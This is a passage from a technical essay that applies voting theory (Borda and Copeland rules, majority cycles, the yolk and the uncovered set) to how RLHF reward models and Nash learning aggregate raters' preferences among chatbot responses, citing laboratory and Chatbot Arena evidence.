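where u is the rater's utility and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. When k is large, raters almost always choose the option they like better. When k is close to zero, they nearly flip a coin.

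Around its midpoint, the curve is almost a straight line with a slope of k/4. If utilities differ by 1/k, the straight line gives a probability of 75% and the true value is 73%. At 2/k, the line reaches 100% while the true value is 88%. So if raters are noisy enough that few of their choices are more predictable than about 73%, the line is a good approximation. Averaging it over raters and over the candidate pool gives

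Borda score of x ≈ 1/2 + (k/4) × (average utility of x − average utility of the pool)

The pool's average utility is the same for every response scored, so it can't affect the ranking. The top-scoring response is the one with the highest average utility among raters, and near-duplicates and missing candidates no longer affect the ranking. Halpern and colleagues report that, in general, comparisons can reliably identify average utility only if the choice curve is linear. Heavy noise makes the curve nearly linear, but each comparison then provides little information, so the company needs many more of them.

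Suppose a rater's utility falls with the square of the distance from their ideal point. A response's average squared distance from the raters' ideal points equals the average for the mean ideal point plus the square of the gap between the response and that mean. The mean therefore has the highest average utility, however many axes there are. For the raters at 0, 0 and 9, with candidates spread evenly from −9 to 18, the median, 0, wins when choices are precise, and the mean, 3, wins when they are very noisy. The approximation behind the noisy result holds across the whole pool only if the noise is heavy. If the noise scale, 1/k, equals the largest difference in utility, a rater who wants 0 would choose 0 over 9 only about 56% of the time.

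If utility instead falls in direct proportion to distance, average utility on a line is highest at the median, and the winner under noise stays at 0. Noise therefore favors the mean only if dislike grows faster than distance. That might hold for tone, where a small slip is harmless but a large one is offensive. It is less plausible for length, since someone who wants 50 words may find 1,000 and 2,000 about equally useless.

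Political scientists have had a similar argument about elections. Hinich (1977) called the median voter result an artifact in *Equilibrium in spatial voting*. Duggan (2004) describes the model behind this view in *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium*. Two candidates each try to win as many votes as possible, and voters care about policy but also have random leanings toward one candidate. If the candidates settle on fixed positions, both choose the policy that maximizes the sum of voters' utilities. When voters' utility falls with the squared distance between a policy and their ideal one, that policy is the mean of the voters' ideals, however small the random leanings are.

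Duggan explains why slight noise doesn't move the outcome from the median to the mean. The theorem that puts the outcome at the mean applies only if the candidates settle on fixed positions, and later work showed that with little noise they never do. They randomize instead, and as the noise shrinks they almost always choose policies close to the median. Reward models don't have this complication, because a Borda score exists at every level of noise and no candidates are competing. When the noise is small, the winning response is close to the point that Feld and Grofman identified, which is sure to be the median only if the responses vary along one axis and the pool is wide enough.

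The result also depends on the kind of noise. Some raters may choose consistently within a day but want longer answers on some days than on others. In the training data, each of them is equivalent to several raters with different ideal points. Feld and Grofman's theorem then applies to this enlarged group, and on a wide, evenly filled line the winner is the median of all the group's ideal points. Duggan reports the corresponding result for elections.

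Some raters may also be noisier than others. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, analyze raters who judge responses by a weighted sum of features, with weights that differ from person to person. If the differences between compared responses follow a bell curve, standard training recovers a weighted average of the raters' preferences, with the least weight on raters whose choices are most predictable. Someone with extremely strong preferences has almost no influence. Choice probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so a rater who already picks one option 99% of the time can hardly register a stronger preference.

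In one example from Aouad and colleagues, a mild majority preference wins despite the noise, as it did with the Pell Grant. The 70% of users who gain 1 unit of utility from an option choose it 73% of the time, and those choices make up 51% of the total. Standard training therefore favors the option however much the other 30% lose. Aouad and colleagues also simulated raters based on real users, and the fitted reward model ranked 12% of comparisons differently from the population's average utility. They show that if preferences are symmetric around their average, the majority in each pair chooses the option with the higher average utility, but that standard training can be biased even then.

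Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, give a limit on how bad the result can be. With utilities between 0 and 1, they prove that the average utility of the Borda winner is at least a fraction

(1 − e⁻ᵏ) / (k × (1 + e⁻ᵏ))

of the best available, however many candidates there are. When k is 1, so that raters choose a perfect option over a worthless one 73% of the time, the guarantee is 46%. When k is 5 and they choose it more than 99% of the time, the guarantee falls to 20%. It gets weaker as raters become more reliable, because precise choices reveal only which option a person prefers, while noisy ones also give some indication of how much. These are worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller. But earlier work found examples almost as bad as the formula allows when k is large, so a better proof could not improve the guarantee much.

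### How many raters could prefer something else to the mean?

If the top-scoring response is at or near the mean, a majority of raters may prefer some alternative. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) shows that, under certain conditions, no alternative can beat the mean voter's favourite if replacing it takes 64% of the vote. For a reward model that selects the mean, this implies that, under those conditions, no more than about 64% of raters would prefer any single alternative.

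Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, summarize the conditions. The ideal points must follow a σ-concave distribution over a bounded region with no dents or holes. Roughly, raters must form one group that thins out away from a single peak, like a bell curve with its tails cut off. The bound holds for any number of axes.

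Raters in separate camps don't meet the conditions. If 70% want a response of 100 words and 30% want 500, the mean is 220 words, but 70% of raters prefer the 100-word response to a 220-word one. Preferences about length may often form a single group with a long tail, but opinions on a divisive political question may not, and the bound is least reliable where raters disagree most sharply.

Without such conditions, a large majority can prefer some alternative to any given response. Crès and Ünver describe a worst case with one more rater than there are axes, where the raters' ideal points are the corners of a triangle, a triangular pyramid or the equivalent in more dimensions. Moving any response inside this shape straight toward the face opposite one rater's corner brings it closer to every other rater's ideal point. All but one of the raters would therefore support the change, which means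 two of three raters with two axes and ten of eleven with ten axes.

Crès and Ünver think this case is less of a threat in politics because candidates' platforms vary along only a few underlying dimensions. They cite studies in which two dimensions explain more than 80% of the variation in votes in nearly every US Congress. They prove that if alternatives vary only along a few randomly chosen directions, the worst case almost certainly becomes nearly symmetric as the number of issues grows. The mean then beats every alternative by majority, as a median would. Responses to a single prompt may also vary in only a few main ways, but those ways depend on the base model's training, so there is no reason to expect them to be random. They could easily be the ones on which raters' preferences are most lopsided.

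## Do the chaos theorems make the selected response arbitrary?

When responses vary along two or more axes, a reward model still ranks one of them first, but a majority of raters may prefer a different one. Usually, every other response would also lose a majority vote to some alternative. Between 1967 and 1979, Charles Plott, Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved the results about majority rule in this situation that are now known as the chaos theorems. Some political theorists concluded that a group voting on several issues at once could end up with almost any outcome. If that were also true of training, a model's responses would depend on arbitrary details of the procedure as much as on what raters want.

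A single reward model can't produce the cycles that the chaos theorems describe, because its scores always rank responses consistently. Repeated rounds of training could, but the drift is likely to be small when there are many raters and they form one group.

### Three raters and no winner

On a line, one response is the median, but in a plane each direction has its own median, and a response beats all others only if it is the median in every direction. Plott's 1967 theorem applies to an odd number of raters, each with a different ideal point, who prefer the nearer of any two responses. A response is then unbeaten only if it is one rater's ideal point and the other raters can be paired so that each pair's ideal points lie on a straight line through it, one on each side.

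Five raters who care about length and technical level could meet this condition. One wants a moderately long, moderately technical answer. The other four form two pairs, and the members of each pair want to depart from that answer in exactly opposite directions. In one pair, one rater wants a long, technical answer and the other a short, simple one. In the second pair, one wants a long, simple answer and the other a short, technical one. If any one of these four wanted a slightly more technical answer, there would no longer be a Condorcet winner.

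Three raters meet the condition only if their ideal points lie on one line. Suppose instead that raters A, B and C have ideal points at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. The table gives the distance from each rater's ideal point to five responses.

| Response | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, a third of the way from A to B | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Q, a third of the way from B to C | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
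| R, a third of the way from C to A | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Center of the triangle | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Midpoint of the side from A to B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

A and B prefer P to R, A and C prefer R to Q, and B and C prefer Q to P. The majority preferences form a cycle, although each rater's ranking is consistent.

The center, which looks like the natural compromise, beats P, Q and R by two votes to one. But it loses to the midpoint of the side between A and B, because both of them prefer the midpoint. The midpoint loses to Q, which loses to the center, so these three responses also form a cycle.

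### From any response to any other

McKelvey proved in 1976 that if raters judge by distance and every response can be beaten by another, a chain of majority votes leads from any response to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended this to much more general preferences, requiring only that raters' utilities vary continuously across the space and that no two raters have the same preferences throughout any small region. The chain can even end at a response that every rater likes less than the one it started from. Someone who chose the order of the votes and knew how everyone would vote could therefore steer the group to almost any response.

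Schofield's 1978 theorem describes where a continuous path can go if a majority supports every tiny movement along it. McKelvey's chains, by contrast, can jump from one side of the space to the other. Miller notes that people often confuse the two results. In a plane, a path like Schofield's can hardly leave the Pareto set, which for these raters is the triangle. A movement loses its majority once the path reaches a line that splits the ideal points in half.

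### How far one vote can move the outcome

The yolk is the smallest circle that intersects every median line, which is a line that splits the ideal points in half. It explains how McKelvey's chains work and how long they must be. When Plott's condition holds, all median lines meet at the winning response and the yolk's radius, r, is zero. In the triangle, the three sides are median lines, and the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle, with r = 0.29.

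One way to find a point that beats a given response is to reflect the response across a median line and stop just short of the reflection. That point is nearer than the original to every rater on the line or beyond it, and those raters are a majority. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, prove that whenever r is above zero, at least one such reflection is farther from the yolk's center than the original response, so repeating the step gives a chain that moves outward forever.

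The next table shows such a chain for the triangle, starting at the center. Each step uses whichever side sends the response farthest out, and the winning response lies just short of the distance shown.

| Vote | Raters in favor | Winner's distance from the center |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 0.58 |
| 2 | B and C | 1.00 |
| 3 | C and A | 1.53 |
| 4 | A and B | 2.00 |

The raters' ideal points are only 0.58 from the center. After four votes, each won by two to one, the group has chosen a response that all three raters like less than the one they started with. A fifth vote would unanimously restore the center and complete a cycle.

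Feld and colleagues use the yolk to bound how far this process can move the outcome. A response always loses to one that is more than 2r closer to the yolk's center, so a single vote can move the outcome outward by at most 2r, and k votes by at most 2kr. In the triangle, 2r is 0.58, and only the first vote moves the outcome that far. If r were 0.01, moving outward by 1 would take at least 50 votes.

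The chain also has to jump back and forth across the space. The fourth jump in the table is about 2.9 long, nearly three times the side of the triangle. If new proposals must resemble the current response, outward movement slows sharply. In one of Feld and colleagues' examples, r is 1 and a proposal can be at most 6 away from the current response. A vote can then move the response outward by the full distance of 2 when it starts 2 from the center, but by only 0.2 when it starts 30 away. Moving inward is much easier, since it takes at most two votes to get from any response to any other that is closer to the center.

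### What a single reward model does with a cycle

Since no set of scores can match a majority cycle, the fitted scores are a compromise. If the pool contains only P, Q and R, fitting to the preferences of raters A, B and C gives all three responses the same score. Tuning then leaves their relative odds unchanged, so users most often see whichever of the three the base model was already most likely to produce.

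Adding the center to the pool breaks the tie. The center has a Borda score of 63%, against 46% for each of the others. If the company also samples the midpoints of the three sides, each midpoint scores 55% and the center falls to 50%. The winner therefore depends on which candidates are sampled, as Feld and Grofman warn, and is somewhat arbitrary. But a Borda ranking never places a response above one that every rater prefers, so the fourth response in the outward chain could not beat the center.

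### Repeated rounds

The chaos theorems become more relevant when a company tunes a model, collects comparisons of its new responses and tunes it again. Suppose raters compare new responses only with the latest model's, and this model almost always gives the same response to a particular prompt. A new response's Borda score then depends only on the share of raters who prefer it to the current one. Each round is in effect a vote between the current response and its challengers, so successive rounds could cycle. The midpoint could replace the center, then Q could replace the midpoint, and then the center could replace Q. Keeping comparisons from earlier rounds in the dataset would make this less likely, because a new response would also have to do well against older ones.

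Gerald Kramer studied a similar process in 1977, with two political parties in place of successive models. The parties take turns, each proposing the platform that would win the most votes against the other's current one. Tovey (1992), in *Dynamical Convergence in the Euclidean Spatial Model*, summarizes Kramer's finding that the platforms converge to the minmax set, the platforms whose worst possible defeat is narrowest. In this sense, competition pulls outcomes toward compromise even when every platform would lose to some other.

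For three raters the result is weak, because the minmax set is the whole triangle. Every response in the triangle loses to something by two votes to one, and none loses unanimously. Tovey also points out two problems with the process. When a challenger wins the most possible votes, the point halfway between it and the current platform does too, so the parties could take ever smaller steps and barely move. And if the process does reach the minmax set, the next challenger may take it back out.

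Tovey proves a stronger result for voters who resist change. If they accept a challenger only when it is closer to their ideal point by more than twice the yolk radius, there are no cycles, and the process stops within a fixed number of votes. For example, with a yolk radius of 0.05, a required gain of 0.2 and a starting point 1 away from the yolk's center, the process stops after at most 10 votes.

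Raters usually have to choose even between responses they find about equally good, so they don't resist change in this way. A company could add some resistance by replacing a response only when a new one wins by a large enough majority. Tovey shows that if the required majority is high enough for some response to be unbeaten, there are no cycles. Even then, the process may never reach an unbeaten response.

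Kramer's parties search for the best possible challenger, but a language model samples its responses, so random challengers may be a better comparison. Tovey cites Ferejohn, McKelvey and Packel, who found in 1984 that with random proposals and majority voting, the current proposal is often inside the yolk.

Feld, Godfrey and Grofman (2014) explain in *The Shapley–Owen Value and the Strength of Small Winsets* why outcomes tend to be central. Some responses lose to far fewer alternatives than others, so they are more likely to win a vote and harder to replace afterward. In a plane, the area covered by the alternatives that beat a response is smallest at one central point, and anywhere else it is larger by π times the squared distance from that point. In the triangle, this area is 0.18 for the center, 0.53 for P, Q or R, and 1.23 for any rater's ideal point. If challengers are drawn uniformly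 from a region that includes all these alternatives, a challenger is about three times as likely to replace P as to replace the center.

Dougherty and Ragan (2024), in *Borda count in a forward agenda*, compared the Borda count with majority rule in simulations where voters made random proposals in a plane. The Borda count moved outcomes to the general area of the Copeland winner. Within 20 rounds, it usually did better than majority rule at reaching the Pareto set and achieving high total utility, but over 1,000 rounds majority rule often did better. They also proved that the Borda count has no stable outcome in many cases where majority rule has one.

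A company that repeats training a few times is closer to the 20-round case, which is a modest argument for standard training over majority labels. The comparison is loose because a company tunes one model on many prompts at once and doesn't vote on each response separately.

### Many raters and divided raters

Majority votes can wander farther when the yolk is larger, and three raters at the corners of a triangle have a large yolk. Miller reports a theorem of Tovey's that the expected radius of the yolk approaches zero as the number of raters grows, provided their ideal points are a random sample from a population with a common median. A common median is a point such that every line through it splits the population in half.

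Simulations suggest that the yolk shrinks fairly quickly as the number of voters grows. Miller describes several simulations that drew ideal points at random in a plane, either evenly over a region or from a bell curve. With several hundred voters, the yolk's average radius was about a quarter of its size for most small groups. In larger groups, the radius was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, so quadrupling the voters halved it. Majority preferences in such a group are close to those of one person at the center of the yolk. In this sense, a large and undivided group of raters nearly has a median rater, even with two axes.

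The theorem requires the population to have a common median. If a third of all raters were close to each corner of the triangle, hiring more raters wouldn't shrink the yolk much, because each new group would have roughly the same three-way conflict.

Two clusters can also produce a large yolk. Miller gives an example with 435 ideal points, 218 on the left and 217 on the right, which resembles the US House of Representatives. Nearly all the median lines cross in a small area between the clusters. But at least one runs down the inner edge of the larger cluster, and the yolk has to reach it. The yolk is therefore much bigger than it would be for an undivided group, and it sits beside the larger cluster instead of halfway between the two. If one ideal point moved from the left cluster to the right, the yolk would switch sides.

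This could matter for a company that trains on majority labels and asks its raters about a topic that splits them almost evenly. Replacing one rater might move the winning response from one cluster's side to the other's. Standard training would be steadier. If the candidates fill a plane evenly, the winner is the mean, and moving one rater in 435 from one cluster to the other shifts the mean by only 1/435 of the distance between the clusters.

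A slightly stricter voting rule also helps. Miller finds that in the two-cluster example, some responses are unbeaten if a challenger needs 230 of the 435 votes, or about 53%. Tovey's result implies that this requirement would also rule out cycles.

### Majority cycles in real comparisons

Theory alone can't establish how common majority cycles are, because the answer depends on the assumptions made about raters. Liu and colleagues prove that cycles become almost certain when rankings are random and some responses may be better than others, but none overwhelmingly better. With three raters, the chance that one response beats all the rest, making it a Condorcet winner, falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses. Going from 100 responses to 10,000 would make a Condorcet winner about ten times less likely.

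This is consistent with the results about small yolks. Among thousands of responses, there is likely to be a cycle, but the responses in it may differ very little. Liu and colleagues' rankings also don't include information about how similar the responses are, so the calculation can't show how different the responses in a cycle would be.

Some of the most direct measurements come from images. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had two groups of five professional designers rank the output of four image generators for the same prompt. The rankings covered nine criteria, including typography, color harmony and overall preference, with 80 prompts for each. The majorities formed a cycle for 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, and for 15% on overall preference in both groups. Random rankings would have produced cycles for 21% of prompts.

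Zhu and colleagues calculated the same figure for samples of five people and four options from older datasets, and got 6% for photo-style images, 11% for types of sushi and 15% for films. These percentages probably overstate how often no option wins, because when three options form a cycle, the fourth may still beat all three. With only five raters, a few careless choices can also create a cycle that a larger group wouldn't have.

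Zhu and colleagues argue that the low rates rule out factions among the designers and suggest a weak shared ranking with individual noise. The first conclusion seems too strong, because a group sharply divided in two can also produce few cycles. If three designers shared one ranking and two had the opposite one, the three would win every vote and there would be no cycles.

Similar measurements for text are hard to make because few datasets have enough people judging the same responses to identify a majority. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes *Community Alignment*, which it calls the first preference dataset in which annotators overlap on prompts. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts in the dataset.

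Much more evidence exists about whole models. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found a Condorcet winner among a selection of models from this data. GPT-4 won more than half of its comparisons with each of the others, though the models as a whole did not fit a single consistent order.

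Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, tested whether any set of scores could explain 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then 88% should prefer A to C. Xing converted the vote shares to log-odds, the scale on which score gaps add up, and found that even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation unexplained. In simulations where a single set of scores produced all the votes, chance alone left an average of 2.5% unexplained, and fewer than one simulation in a hundred reached 4.2%.

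The mismatch is statistically convincing but very small. No individual loop of three models stood out, and when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened to a p-value of 0.06. The mismatch also doesn't measure how often majorities cycle. If 73% preferred A to C in the example above, no scores would fit exactly, but majorities would still rank A first and C last. And because the votes cover many prompts and many people, they can't show whether majorities cycle over responses to any one prompt.

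Other papers report cycles where the voters aren't people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters choosing between language models. In 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, at least one set of three measures produced a cycle. Conflicting criteria can therefore produce cycles easily, but raters' priorities may be much more alike than accuracy and running time are.

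*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes a deliberately constructed dataset of cycles. Each cycle has three responses, where A was rated higher than B for honesty, B higher than C for helpfulness, and C higher than A for honesty. The cycle comes from switching criteria, since the order on honesty alone is C, A, B. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes a training method for partly cyclic preferences, based on the hypothesis that people rank responses consistently by general quality but not by style.

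A single judge can also be inconsistent. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested Llama 3 models as judges on two public datasets and looked for cases where a judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C. A more reliable judge would remove this problem, but majority cycles can occur even when every rater is consistent.

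## What does the uncovered set say about which responses can win?

In a majority cycle, every response loses to at least one other, but some are still weaker candidates than the rest. In 1980 Nicholas Miller proposed a way to rule out the weaker ones, leaving what is called the uncovered set. When raters form one large group, this set is small and central. A training method that always picks from it therefore produces responses close to the median rater's favorite, even when responses vary along several axes. Training on majority labels always picks from the uncovered set of the candidate pool. Nash learning from human feedback, a newer method, has a weaker guarantee, and standard training has none.

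### Covering

Suppose raters compare four responses to the same prompt. Each figure is the percentage of raters who prefer the row's response to the column's.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60 | 40 | 55 |
| b | 40 | – | 60 | 55 |
| c | 60 | 40 | – | 20 |
| d | 45 | 45 | 80 | – |

All four responses belong to one majority cycle, because a beats b, b beats d, d beats c, and c beats a. In Miller's terms, one response covers another if it beats that response and everything that response beats. Here b covers d, because d beats only c and b beats both c and d. The uncovered set contains the responses that nothing covers, which are a, b and c.

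Feld, Grofman and colleagues use an equivalent definition in *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games*. A response is uncovered if it can defeat every other response, either directly or through one intermediate response. For example, c loses to b directly but defeats it through a, because c beats a and a beats b. Response d can't defeat b either way, because the only response d beats also loses to b.

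A third definition shows how the set depends on the candidate pool. As Brandt (2008) explains in *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments*, a response is uncovered exactly when it is the Condorcet winner of some group of candidates and adding any other candidates to that group would leave it with no Condorcet winner. The pair a and c is such a group, because c wins it and adding b, d or both creates a cycle. The pair c and d, which d wins, doesn't qualify because adding b makes b the Condorcet winner.

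If a response beats all the others, it covers them all and is the only uncovered response. With single-peaked preferences on one axis, that response is the median rater's favorite.

### Why uncovered responses are central

The uncovered set lies inside the Pareto set. In the spatial model, any response outside the Pareto set has an alternative that every rater likes better. Any rater who prefers the original response to some third response must also prefer the alternative to that third response, so the alternative wins every vote that the original wins. The alternative also beats the original, so the original is covered.

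Richard McKelvey showed in 1986 that the uncovered set also lies within four yolk radii of the yolk's center. The proof follows from the fact that a response always loses to one that is more than 2r closer to the center, where r is the yolk's radius:

1. Take a response y that is more than 4r from the center.
2. Anything that y beats must be more than 2r from the center, since y loses to everything closer than that.
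3. The center beats every response that is more than 2r away, so it beats y and everything y beats.

The center therefore covers y. For the three raters at the corners of a triangle, 4r is 1.15, twice the distance from the center to any rater's ideal point, so the bound excludes only responses that are already outside the Pareto set. For a large, undivided group, it excludes almost every response. For example, if r were 0.02 and the ideal points extended to a distance of 1 from the center, every uncovered response would be within 0.08 of the center.

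The uncovered set is usually smaller than the bound. Miller examined many arrangements of ideal points by computer and found that the set's boundary was generally about 2r to 2.5r from the center. The responses that the center does not cover form a compact core with several long arms. Other central responses leave similar cores uncovered, but with arms in different directions, so together the central responses cover most of the arms.

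Covering rarely separates responses that are close together, because inside the Pareto set one response usually covers another only if it is substantially closer to the yolk's center. The uncovered set can therefore exclude a response that is much too long, but it can't be used to choose between two good ones that differ by a few words.

The uncovered set is also less central when raters form two camps. The yolk is then large and lies beside the bigger camp, so the uncovered set shifts toward that camp too.

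### Committees in the laboratory

In 1978 Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott asked five-person committees to choose a point on a plane by majority vote. Each member had an ideal point and earned more money the closer the committee's choice was to it. The members took turns proposing changes and voted on them until a majority wanted to stop. In one series of experiments, no point could beat all the others, but the committees still chose similar, central points.

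At the time, nobody had a practical way to calculate the uncovered set. *The uncovered set and its applications*, by Bianco, Kam and colleagues, describes how their group later calculated it by laying a grid over the plane and checking which points beat which in one or two steps. Of the 15 committees in that series, 12 had chosen a point inside the uncovered set, and another had chosen one very close to its boundary.

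Bianco, Lynch and colleagues then ran their own experiments in *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* (2008). Voting started from a point outside the Pareto set. The five-person groups could exchange anonymous messages, while the 35-person groups had little or no communication.

| Group | Sessions | Outcomes in the uncovered set | Including near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, first arrangement | 28 | 100% | 100% |
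| 5 people, second arrangement | 28 | 61% | 75% |
| 35 people, first arrangement | 25 | 40% | 64% |
| 35 people, second arrangement | 22 | 45% | 59% |

The second row is stronger evidence than the first. In the first arrangement, the uncovered set took up about 64% of the Pareto set, so any group that chose a fairly central compromise would probably land in it. Moving one person's ideal point reduced the share to 18%, and most outcomes still fell inside. In the 35-person sessions, the ideal points formed two clusters, and the researchers moved a few people between them to change which cluster had the majority. More than half the outcomes were outside the uncovered set, though many were close, and outcomes shifted with the set when the majority changed.

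Bianco and colleagues also tested a rival prediction, that outcomes cluster evenly around the point that loses to the fewest alternatives. This point is always uncovered, and majority-labeled training would select it if candidates filled the plane evenly. They divided the plane into four slices around the point. If only distance from it mattered, each slice would contain about a quarter of the outcomes, but slices that contained more of the uncovered set had more of the outcomes.

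In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, Sauermann (2016) had committees decide repeatedly while their members' preferences stayed the same. When a Condorcet winner existed, their choices drifted away from it over time, and committees without one showed no noticeable difference in behavior. He later varied the distance between members' ideal points on a plane of 200 by 150 units, and this distance mattered much more than whether a Condorcet winner existed. Decisions moved an average of 6 to 9 units per round when the ideal points were close together and 25 to 28 units when they were far apart.

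Theorists had expected committees to choose outcomes in the uncovered set because members who think ahead would avoid proposing something that a better option could easily replace. Sauermann doubts that people reason this way, since researchers took more than two decades to work out how to calculate the set. He suggests that the committees were trying to be fair. Central points usually give members similar payoffs, so a fair choice tends to be in the uncovered set.

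To separate the two explanations, Sauermann (2021), in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, changed which points gave equal payoffs without moving the uncovered set. When the equal-payoff points were inside the set, 94% of decisions were too, compared with only 4% when those points were outside it. This is strong evidence that fairness explains much of the set's earlier success, at least in small groups whose members can see one another's payoffs.

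Neither explanation applies well to people who rate a chatbot's responses. They don't negotiate, and they usually don't know what other raters want or which comparisons will come next. The committee results are therefore weak evidence about training. The mathematics of how each training method combines raters' choices is a better guide.

### Majority labels pick an uncovered response

A reward model trained on majority labels ranks responses by Copeland score, the number of other responses each one beats. A top-ranked response is always uncovered, because if x covers y, then x beats y and everything y beats, so x has at least one more win than y. In the table, a and b tie for first with two wins each, while c and d have one each. The uncovered set also includes c, so the Copeland rule is more selective.

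This guarantee applies only to the candidate pool. A response that the company never sampled could cover the winner, and the bound of four yolk radii assumes that the yolk's center is a candidate. If the most central candidate is a distance e from that center, the same proof shows that the winner is within e + 4r of it. The winner is therefore still close to the middle if the yolk is small and the pool is varied, but it will be long-winded if every response in the pool is.

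The guarantee also requires accurate majority labels and a reward model that can score each response independently. If either condition fails, a covered response could rank first.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

No set of scores can represent a majority cycle, so some researchers have proposed training without scores. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes one such method, Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses, y and y′, and predicts P(y over y′), the share of people who prefer y to y′.

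The company then treats tuning as a game between two language models. Each chooses how often to give each response, and each tries to have its responses preferred to the other's. The tuned model π solves

max over π of min over π′ of average P(y over y′)

where y comes from π and y′ comes from its opponent, π′. The solution is the model that does best against its toughest opponent. Since both sides have the same options, it wins at least half of the comparisons on average, whatever the opponent does. Voting theorists call this kind of probability mix a maximal lottery.

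If one response beats all the others by majority, the lottery always gives that response, such as blue for the five people who ranked colors. Otherwise, it mixes several responses. For the cycle of P, Q and R in the triangle, it gives each one a third of the time.

For the four responses in the table, the lottery picks response a 67% of the time, d 22% and c 11%. Against this mix, a, c and d each win exactly 50% of comparisons, while b wins only 46%. A company using the method would therefore sometimes give users d but never b, even though b covers d. This happens because the size of a win matters in this game, and d beats c by 80% to 20%, while b beats c by only 60% to 40%.

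### Two kinds of covering

This result is consistent with a theorem that may seem to rule it out. Banks, Duggan and Le Breton (1998), in *Bounds for Mixed Strategy Equilibria and the Spatial Model of Elections*, prove that in games like this, the equilibrium mix includes only uncovered options. But they define covering by payoffs, which in Nash learning are vote shares. By this definition, x covers y if x beats y and also gets at least as large a share of the vote as y does against every other response. So b doesn't cover d, because d gets a larger share against c than b does. Nothing else covers d either, so the theorem allows d in the lottery.

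The proof is short when there are finitely many responses. Suppose both players use the same equilibrium mix, which sometimes gives y, and suppose x covers y. A player who replaced y with x would never do worse, and would do better whenever the opponent gave y, because x beats y. The original mix was therefore not an equilibrium. McKelvey claimed the result for elections in 1986, but Banks and colleagues found an error in his proof. He had assumed that an equilibrium never includes an option if another does at least as well against every option and better against some, but it can. A covered option is ruled out because it also loses directly to the option that covers it.

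Covering by vote share is harder than covering by majority, so it leaves a larger uncovered set. In the color example, blue beats both other colors and is the only uncovered color by majority. By vote share, red is uncovered too, because everyone prefers red to green and only 60% prefer blue to green. The lottery still picks only blue, so the theorem can allow responses that the lottery never picks.

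Nash learning therefore has a weaker guarantee than majority labels. Its responses stay in the Pareto set of the candidate pool, because if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets at least as many votes as the other against any opponent. But the proof of the four-yolk-radii bound uses only who wins each vote, so it doesn't cover a lottery based on vote shares.

A company could restore the bound by changing the payoffs to 1 for a majority win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The two definitions of covering then agree, as long as no two different responses tie. For the four responses, the new equilibrium gives a, b and c a third of the time each and never gives d. However, small errors in the preference model matter more under these payoffs. If the model predicts 49% when the true share is 51%, the payoff changes from 1 to −1.

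Shi and colleagues work out which payoffs guarantee that the tuned model gives the Condorcet winner when there is one. Every losing vote share must have a lower payoff than a tie, and every winning share must have at least the payoff of a tie. The exact values don't matter, so even an inaccurate preference model leads to the Condorcet winner if it predicts the right majority for each pair and treats a response compared with itself as a tie.

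They also study Smith consistency, which requires the tuned model to give only responses from the Smith set, or top cycle, the smallest group in which every response beats every response outside it. If there are no ties, a continuous payoff guarantees Smith consistency if it meets two conditions. Losing vote shares must have a lower payoff than a tie, and opposite vote shares, such as 60% and 40%, must have payoffs equally far above and below that of a tie. Ordinary Nash learning meets both conditions.

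Smith consistency is useful when a few responses clearly beat the rest. It excludes almost nothing when responses vary freely along several axes, because every possible response is then in one top cycle, by McKelvey's theorem. The top cycle in the table also contains all four responses. In these cases, a model could satisfy Smith consistency with responses far from anything raters want. The theorem about uncovered options rules those responses out.

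A lottery gives users more variety than a single winner, but the mix need not reflect how many people like each response. For example, the two people in five who prefer red never get it. Shi and colleagues prove that, in general, no smooth payoff can guarantee that the equilibrium matches a chosen distribution of responses, such as one meant to represent the full range of preferences.

### Standard training can pick a covered response

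Standard training ranks the four responses by Borda score, which puts d first at 55%, followed by a and b at 51% and c at 43%. Response d is the only one covered by majority, but its large win over c outweighs its narrow losses to a and b.

In the spatial model, the winner can also be far from the yolk. For the three raters who wanted lengths of 0, 0 and 9, every line that splits the ideal points in half passes through 0, even if the candidates also vary in tone. The yolk's radius is zero, so 0 is the only uncovered response. With two axes and an evenly filled pool, standard training picks the mean, 3, and no multiple of the yolk's radius limits its distance from the center.

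The methods should agree when raters form one symmetric group, because the mean of their ideal points is then close to the yolk's center. Their predictions differ most when preferences are lopsided. If most raters want short answers and a minority want very long ones, standard training should produce longer answers than training on majority labels. Researchers could test this by labeling the same comparisons both ways.

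### Which predictions have been tested on language models?

Maura-Rivero and colleagues found in a color experiment that standard training can select a covered response in practice as well as in theory. The tuned model answered "red" almost every time, even though blue covers red. They also tested Nash-style training on language models and reported that it followed majority preferences and handled cycles more reliably than standard RLHF.

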